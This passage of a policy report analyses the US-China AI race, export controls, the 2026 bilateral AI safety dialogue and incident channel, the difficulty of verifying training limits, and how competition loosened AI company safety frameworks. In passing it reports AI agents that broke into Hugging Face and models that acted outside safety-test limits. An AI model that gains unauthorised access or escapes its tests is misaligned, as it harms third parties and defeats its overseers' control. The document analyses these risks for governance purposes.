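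They dispute the fourth assumption, arguing that the signs of a real race were missing in 2025. Governments invested relatively little in frontier models, researchers moved between countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. Some of this evidence may be out of date, because the US government has since done much more to restrict China's access to computing power. Their other argument, which doesn't depend on this evidence, is that if China isn't racing, an American attempt to win could convince it to start.

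They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. Yet many supporters of racing believe the United States is in roughly this position. Their argument, like Katzke and Futerman's, depends on American restraint affecting China's choices.

### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to relations between states. Of the three dangers they describe, being overtaken is the weakest argument against racing. They point out that only one country can win and that it may not be the United States. But a country that holds back could also lose. The danger is a reason not to race mainly if American racing would provoke a Chinese effort that otherwise wouldn't happen.

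Their argument about war is stronger. A race would speed up the automation of weapons, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that was falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. It is also harder to compare AI systems than to count missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. One side might not know that a secret cyberattack had already weakened its defences.

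Leaders might also fear that a rival's AI would soon be able to find their submarines or intercept their missiles. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could do this, because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence. Even if he is right, the fear could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis. Taiwan makes the danger worse, since it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

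The third danger is loss of control, since a race favours less careful developers. Rendall and colleagues add that a race diverts money from safety research and encourages secrecy. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one can determine the risk for everybody. As evidence, they cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That count is a poor guide to today's frontier, which only a few companies can afford to reach, but those companies also disagree about safety, so the basic argument still applies.

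### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a prominent supporter of both an American lead and slowing down. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he called for pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. He also urged democracies to keep their lead over China "as large as possible", according to NDTV. The two proposals are connected because, in his view, the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

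Amodei calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and a potential military threat to democracies' existence. Anthropic describes a possible 2028 in which authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use the best models for "automated repression at scale". Such repression could last much longer than earlier forms. Dictators have always needed large numbers of soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A government that could replace most of them with AI might never fall. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, also consider permanent totalitarian rule a reasonable fear.

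Some evidence supports the military concern. Rozen and Vicens cite an earlier Reuters report that Chinese military researchers have used outputs from leading American models to train their own systems. A country with a long lead in cyberattacks or weapons design might also be able to coerce its rivals without going to war. If the United States stopped while China continued, people would still have to live with powerful AI, but American voters and courts would have less influence over it.

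In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak also wants democracies to keep an edge. The size and duration of that edge matter because, in his story of a bad decade, a temporary advantage tempts one side to strike first.

For people worried about misalignment, the strongest argument for a US lead is that it would give more time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of it for extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. The United States could then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. If careful work takes years, as Alexander suspects, even one extra year could be very valuable.

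Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes that China won't start a war before the United States finishes. The United States would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

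The size of the lead is an equally serious problem. A lead of 12 to 14 months would allow about a year of extra safety work before China caught up, but a lead of two to three months allows three months at most. Several competing American companies share the lead, so one that stopped to work on safety would lose ground to the others long before it had to worry about China. OpenAI nevertheless stopped training its research model in July 2026, when the lead over China was already short.

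### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Military power also depends on factories, energy, minerals and alliances, so a slightly better model wouldn't automatically let China dominate other countries. If Chinese models were two months ahead, American companies would lose customers and might face more dangerous cyberattacks, but the United States would still have its nuclear weapons and nearly equal AI.

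How bad a decisive Chinese lead would be depends on whether anyone could control the AI. A misaligned superintelligence would be equally dangerous whether it was built in China or the United States. If the AI obeyed its owners, their values would matter enormously. The best reason to prefer an American lead is that American leaders still face elections and courts, while no election could remove the Chinese government from power. That difference would shrink if an American president or company used the AI to escape those limits.

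China might be more careful than the United States about losing control of AI, because a ruling party determined to keep its power has good reason to fear a system it can't command. But secrecy and fear of punishment could stop an engineer from reporting a problem, and the public would be less likely to hear about it. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger.

A simple calculation shows how much the answer matters. Suppose that a world in which the United States wins and keeps control is worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that losing control is worth 0. Without racing, the United States has a 70% chance of winning, and there is a 10% risk that the winner loses control. Racing raises the American chance of winning to 90% but also raises the risk. The expected value is:

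(1 − risk of losing control) × (chance the US wins × 0.9 + chance China wins × value of a Chinese victory)

| Value if China wins and keeps control | Highest risk at which racing is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 12% |

Someone who considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control should accept up to triple the original risk, while someone who thinks it would be only slightly worse than an American one should accept almost no increase. These numbers are invented, and the most doubtful may be the rise in the American chance of winning from 70% to 90%. If American racing made China race just as hard, that chance might not rise at all, and no extra risk would be justified.

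### What do export controls do?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the US government tightened the rules a year later to cover less powerful chips, more kinds of equipment and shipments through other countries.

Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was one of Oracle's largest cloud customers. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for Chinese companies. The Biden administration responded with a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, but nobody enforced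 it.

The Trump administration replaced it on 16 November 2026 with a narrower rule aimed at rented computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to large amounts of computing power. The rule applies worldwide. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Leading developers use many times that number.

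Linked data centres are counted together, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by dividing its work among them. It might still rent smaller amounts from unconnected sites, but training one large model that way would be difficult. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the government presumes the supplier knows about a prohibited use.

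The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks companies there are more likely to pass them on. American-owned recipients are exempt if they report regularly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also adds licensing for the United Arab Emirates but drops an earlier control on the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. Officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban. It took effect on 19 November and gave data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to measure its effects.

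### Do the controls lengthen the lead or sharpen the rivalry?

They probably do both. Asia Society stresses that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank while Washington was tightening its controls. The controls didn't preserve the American lead, but they may have slowed its decline. Chinese companies could also get around them by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or distilling American models, which saves much of the computing power needed to develop a model independently. The November rule addresses only renting and smuggling, and it makes distillation more attractive.

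Export controls can reduce their own effectiveness over time. China is investing heavily in its own chips, and the restrictions give its companies a reason to buy them. If those chips become good enough, the United States will lose much of its influence. Controls are therefore most useful if the critical period is expected soon, while people who expect AGI in the 2040s have more reason to worry that controls will help create a stronger competitor.

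The controls' effect on the rivalry is easier to see. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define slowing a rival as one of the two things a racing country does, so China could reasonably interpret the controls as a sign that the United States is racing. China's commerce ministry has accused Washington of seeking a monopoly and threatened countermeasures over the copying accusations. China can also restrict exports of rare earths, which American companies need for missiles, drones and other advanced products. Swanson (2025) reports in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* that, after trade talks in 2025, the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies owned by those on its blacklists.

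Economic separation could make war more likely too. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, argues that China would have less to lose from invading Taiwan if it no longer depended on trade. He supports denying China technology that threatens American security, but opposes a complete break between the two economies.

Supporters can reply that controls give the United States leverage to negotiate an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. This would work only if Washington offered to relax its controls in return, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's aim of keeping the lead as large as possible.

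## Can Washington and Beijing agree on AI safety?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had not agreed to any limits on AI development. Exchanging warnings takes little trust, but if they agreed to a limit, each government would want to know what was happening inside the other's data centres.

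### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments resumed official talks on AI safety in 2026 after a two-year halt, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May, but didn't formalise it.

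On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then announced the AI dialogue and said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the meeting was part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations. This puts senior officials who already meet often in charge of AI, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs or chips could easily stop the talks. The Korea Times argues for separating AI safety from the economic contest so that neither side can use it as a bargaining chip.

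Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington later that week. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump also ruled out slowing AI down. The two governments didn't agree on what to call the technology. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

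Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These exchanges would not place any obligations on companies.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Trump told Fox News that they both wanted safety rules and would work together on reasonable ones (Reuters, in The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*). On the same trip he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control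 of military SI*. He may mean that each country should write its own rules, but that would leave little for a joint agreement to cover.

Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the interview Bessent first applied the principle to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" operations. A defence system that fires at incoming missiles within seconds might break the broader rule but comply with the narrower one.

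The word "involved" is also vague, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but has little chance to disagree with it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to depend on such recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower but much clearer commitment in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

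The second round of the dialogue was separate from the summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether it went ahead as planned or produced anything. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an incident channel would work

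The two governments have said little about how the channel would operate, so most of the detail comes from outside experts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and appoint technical staff to handle the messages, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutes. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

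The United States hasn't completed the first step. It still has no federal reporting requirement, so Washington could learn about an incident from the news.

Experts also disagree about which incidents should require a warning. Triolo suggests that governments notify each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have, because the attack did little damage.

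Timing would have been a problem under either threshold. OpenAI took nine days to connect the July break-in with its own agents. Meanwhile, American officials would have had nothing to report, while Chinese investigators might have been looking at what seemed to be a coordinated attack from the United States. A useful channel would therefore need to carry urgent questions as well as confirmed reports. Chinese models could cause the same problem in reverse. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) includes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the models that acted outside the intended limits of safety tests in 2026.

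The government that receives a warning also has to decide whether to believe it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either country would assure the other that a deliberate attack wasn't under way. A government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. Detailed records of the agents' actions would make an innocent explanation more convincing, but they might also reveal what the model can do or expose an unfixed software flaw. As a compromise, the government giving the warning could immediately share which systems the agents had reached and how to shut them out, but withhold how they got in until the flaw was fixed.

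Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, has called for something more formal than a hotline. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which draws on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators, proposes that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then set rules for which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and for what should happen if a government fails to report one.

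Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that the new channel doesn't depend on trust, only on both sides recognising that they share certain vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to set one up, but Belgrade suggests that political leaders might prefer not to answer during a crisis until they had decided how to respond.

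### What do China's own rules require?

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers several of the dangers that most worry American safety researchers, including recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the framework gives independent evaluators no legal right to ongoing access to a model while a company trains it.

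China's binding rules have a different purpose. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services apply when a company offers AI to the public in mainland China. Some services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms. After launch, companies must control content, protect users and label AI-generated content.

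American proposals would bring outsiders into the company much earlier. Under Dario Amodei's plan, an outside expert with almost as much access as an employee, called an embedded evaluator, would watch training as it happened. Dangerous capabilities would trigger checkpoints before a model was finished.

| Measure | When it applies | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | When a company serves the public, with inspection of how it trained the model | Government regulators | Binding |
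| China's Framework 3.0 | Throughout development, including training | Mainly the developer | Guidance |
| Amodei's proposal | During training | Independent experts inside the company | Not US law |

China's binding rules for public chatbots are therefore stronger than anything in American federal law, but its rules are weaker for research models that a company never releases, such as the one involved in OpenAI's July attack. Zhao adds that publishing a model's weights for anyone to download may not clearly count as offering a service to the public, which matters because Chinese companies publish so many.

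Concordia AI, a research group cited by the Korea Times, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But it also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. Chinese researchers seem to be taking the risks more seriously, but many companies still give outsiders no way to judge how safe their models are.

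Testing before release is the most likely subject for a further agreement, since both countries already do some of it. China has security assessments, and the US government has what the German Marshall Fund calls a nominally voluntary review. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, also proposes that the next talks cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared tests would make it harder for a company to excuse poor safety work by pointing to its foreign rivals. They would not address accidents during training or a government that kept its best model secret.

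### What would inspectors have to check?

Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, would like a deeper agreement in which each country would monitor the other's data centres to prevent illegal training. Both would train new models at a slow, agreed rate, so that researchers could test each generation thoroughly before release and keep watching it afterwards.

Inspectors would first need to know how many advanced chips each country had. Few factories can make them, so inspectors should be able to track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Existing chips are harder to count, because some were smuggled into China and China also makes its own. Large data centres are easier to find, since they use a lot of electricity and their buildings and cooling equipment are visible by satellite.

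The hardest part is finding out what the chips are doing. From outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is running an old model for customers. Reinforcement learning makes the two even more alike, because the model also generates huge numbers of answers during training. Yonadav Shavit suggested a solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of it and check whether the results matched.

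Rival governments have never tried such a system. It would also have to show that chips were not used for undeclared work, without revealing the model's weights or the company's methods. American companies that accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors without strong guarantees of secrecy.

Even good inspections would probably miss some chips. Suppose the largest legal training run uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, and one country has 10,000 hidden chips. It would need 900 days to complete the same run, which gives inspectors almost two and a half years to notice. But if better methods halve the computing power needed every year, the same run would need only an eighth as much three years later, and the hidden chips could finish it in about 113 days. Either the limits would have to become stricter over time, or the inspectors would have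 to find smaller and smaller stocks. For a similar reason, Alexander is more hopeful about a slowdown than a complete stop. He expects small groups outside American and Chinese control could eventually overtake everyone who had stopped.

The type of limit also affects who gains from it. Beijing is likely to prefer a shared cap on capability, which would let China catch up, while Washington is likely to prefer that both countries slow down by the same proportion, which would preserve the US lead. This disagreement might be easier to settle now that the gap is only two or three months than when it was a year.

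The agreements of 2026 include no count of chips, no right to visit a data centre and no definition of a forbidden training run. Katzke and Futerman's argument offers some hope, because inspections needn't be perfect if both governments believe that cheating would endanger the cheater too. But a government that sees AI mainly as a source of wealth and military power doesn't believe this, and would have to rely on the inspectors.

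### What does Cold War arms control suggest?

Bitter rivals can make useful agreements, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The AI incident channel is a close equivalent, and neither Cold War agreement required inspectors or limited weapons.

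The limits that followed depended on what each side could check. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections to detect them. In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. Regular inspections of missile sites came only with a 1987 treaty, 24 years after the hotline. An agreement on AI that took as long would arrive in 2050.

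Missiles were also easier to limit than AI would be. A missile silo has one purpose, but the same data centre can serve a hospital and train a dangerous model. Private companies own most data centres, whereas governments owned the missiles. AI models can also be copied onto a hard drive. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is a closer comparison in one respect, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens. That treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it.

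### Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

Some strategists think governments could restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it produce a decisive advantage. A government might begin by spying on the rival's developers, then secretly corrupt their training runs, and finally attack data centres or their power supply. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for sole control of superintelligence. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

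This has the advantage of needing no inspectors or trust. It could also help negotiations, because a government that feared sabotage would have a reason to prove its data centres were harmless.

But a threat works only if both sides know what will trigger it. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, the start of rapid self-improvement might look from outside like an ordinary month at an AI company. A government might therefore act too early and attack a normal business, or wait for proof and act too late.

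Sabotage also has to work in advance, and possibly many times. Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after an attack, which submarines can preserve for decades. Stopping an AI project is more like stopping a country from building its first bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and carried on. A developer that expected sabotage would hide its work and spread it over more sites, which would also make a later treaty harder to verify.

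More seriously, sabotage could start a war between nuclear powers. It could also undermine the incident channel. If both governments were known to plan secret cyberattacks on data centres, neither would easily believe that runaway agents had attacked one by accident.

Finally, the threat deters a country from pulling far ahead, but it does little about misalignment when both advance together. Two equal rivals could leave each other's data centres alone and still build systems that nobody could control. Wang himself, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, VOA reports.

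### How likely is a negotiated pause?

In June 2026, Alexander estimated that if the United States decided it wanted a pause and asked China to negotiate, there would be a 15% chance of the talks producing a well-designed pause that satisfied both governments and most of the AI safety community. Alexander considers it far-fetched that the United States would do this under Trump. If there were a one-in-five chance that it would, the overall chance of such a pause would be 3%.

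He gives two reasons for hope. Chinese leaders have said that they worry about AI, mostly because of unemployment but sometimes because of threats to human survival. China is also behind, so almost any delay helps it. But China experts in Washington told him that Beijing is a notoriously difficult negotiating partner that never agrees to anything, and he expects the Trump administration to mishandle the talks in some way. Many people have designed ways to check compliance, but these could have unnoticed flaws, or leaders might not trust them.

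The argument that delay helps China is weaker than it looks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep going. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can currently agree on. Chan likewise calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Since June, the incidents and the new dialogue have made cooperation easier to imagine, but Washington has tightened its chip controls and accused Chinese companies of theft.

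Alexander's 40% chance of a pause at any time before the point of no return includes scenarios where an AI disaster frightens both governments, or where Americans elect a president who wants to negotiate. A new president is very unlikely to bring about a pause this decade, because the next one takes office in January 2029 and would have less than a year to reach a deal before 2030. A pause in the 2020s therefore probably requires Trump to change his mind, and a severe warning shot is the most likely thing to change it.

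A pause would also carry risks. Alexander guesses that during a 30-year pause, humanity would face a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. The combined risk is about 14%, not far below the 20% he gives for extinction from AI. He still thinks a long pause would probably be worthwhile, partly because it might also prevent lesser disasters such as dictatorship. He considers a five-year pause an easy choice, since at the same yearly rate its risk would be about 2.5%.

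## Does rivalry between AI companies weaken their safety work?

A treaty to slow AI development looks unlikely this decade, so safety depends heavily on how careful the companies choose to be. Race models predict that a developer with a close rival will take fewer precautions, and some company decisions since 2023 fit that prediction. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, citing competition as one reason. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have rules that allow weaker safeguards when a rival's are weak. Yet in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also put more resources into safety and delayed some of their own work.

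### The if-then idea

Anthropic (2023) set out the original scheme in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It borrowed the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level set out the precautions needed for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic put its best model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. It would also reach level 3 if it could complete half of a set of tasks meant to detect early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

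The policy worked in steps:

1. Anthropic would test each new model during training for signs that it was approaching the next level.
2. Before training a level 3 model, it would improve its security enough to stop most thieves from stealing the model.
3. It would release the model only if expert testers, trying hard to misuse it, found no risk of catastrophe.
4. If the precautions for any step weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release until they were.

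The fourth step was supposed to make the others happen, because anyone at the company who wanted to launch a model had a reason to help finish the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that governments would later turn such rules into law. It called this a "race to the top".

A footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy warned of a race to the bottom and ruled out lowering a model's safety level on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identifies one narrow exception. In an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

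### What happened to the promise to pause?

That exception grew over the next two and a half years:

| Version of the policy | If safeguards aren't ready | How rivals affect the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Same | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
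| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause | Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead, or if its rivals are demonstrably safe and it can't match them |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own commitments, which apply whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are much stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix gives the two cases in which the company still promises to delay. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

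Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In race models, this is one of the most dangerous situations. Leading companies were already close together in November 2026, so the promise for a company with a clear lead would probably have required nothing then.

Both promises also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which suggests that such a model may be near. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's baseline is Anthropic's own earlier pace rather than the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024.

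### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic mainly argues that the world could become less safe if one careful company stopped while others carried on. The companies with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace, and the careful one would be unable to study the most advanced models. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement that Firstpost reports, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

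This is unusually direct evidence that competition weakened a safety rule, but Anthropic also gives other reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the planned safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve, such as security against the world's most capable state hackers, which the think tank RAND calls "currently not possible".

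Competition makes some of these problems worse. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people do dangerous biological work, but such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results arrive. A company without close rivals could wait for the results. It could also wait for better security, though that might take years. The political problem is different, because a government can neglect AI safety no matter how many companies are competing.

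Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The promise was valuable mainly because it would still apply when it became hard to keep. By removing it before then, Anthropic showed other companies that such promises may be dropped before they are needed. Admitting early that it might not keep the promise was still better than breaking it in secret.

Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025 that is harder to explain. In the same month that it first applied its level 3 safeguards to a model, it narrowed the level 3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, according to its revision history (Anthropic, 2026). Rivalry may have contributed to this, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

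Version 3.0 did add requirements. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the risks rivals already create are a major reason for its decision to go ahead, its board and the independent trust that helps govern the company must both approve the report. If a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, outside experts must review the full version and publish their opinion. Version 3.2 lets the trust request such reviews itself. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to hide a dangerous decision, but the outside reviewers can't block it.

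### What do other companies' policies allow?

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models. These six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's and Amazon's clauses are vague, and may mean only that a model isn't considered dangerous if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

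OpenAI's clause, which was not in its first Preparedness Framework (2023), is more specific. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

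Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of another change in the same update, which made tests for AI-generated disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, including limits on political campaigning. The clause is by definition a response to competition, but the change to disinformation tests may have been unrelated to it.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a line to its safety framework saying that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it removed the line in September. The newer version still allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weak security. This makes some sense, because guarding a model closely achieves little if anyone can download one that is just as dangerous.

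These clauses are hard to apply responsibly. A company would have to show that a rival's model had crossed a threshold, that its safeguards were weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it would struggle to judge a rival's model. Companies also keep some safeguards secret. Even if the comparison is right, some harms, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of people who use an unsafe model. Williams and colleagues add that people could combine two models with different strengths to do what neither could alone.

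OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival offers limited reassurance. If OpenAI blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival with an equally capable model blocked 50%, OpenAI could cut its figure to 60% and still be more protective. A third company could then cite both to justify blocking only 55%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and that condition is the hardest to check. Williams and colleagues warn that standards could fall suddenly, when several companies react to one careless rival, or gradually, through many small steps that nobody notices.

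All this shows what companies want to be free to do, which is weaker evidence than an actual reduction in safeguards. The if-then rules have also had some effect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at this level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, had criticised OpenAI for not yet working out what those safeguards would be and said the framework wasn't "much of a commitment".

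In August 2026, with Astra near the threshold, OpenAI began rewriting the framework again, this time making the rules stricter. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, saying that researchers could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power. A rival without it could train and run noticeably more AI on the same chips. OpenAI accepted that disadvantage in a close race, but only after its agents had broken into another company.

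### Do companies test less when they are in a hurry?

Testing time is difficult to compare between companies, and the changes they have announced are hard to blame on competition alone. Anthropic planned full tests for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. In its first year it finished one round three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had made teams test often instead of thoroughly. The longer interval could easily be an improvement if models don't change too much in six months.

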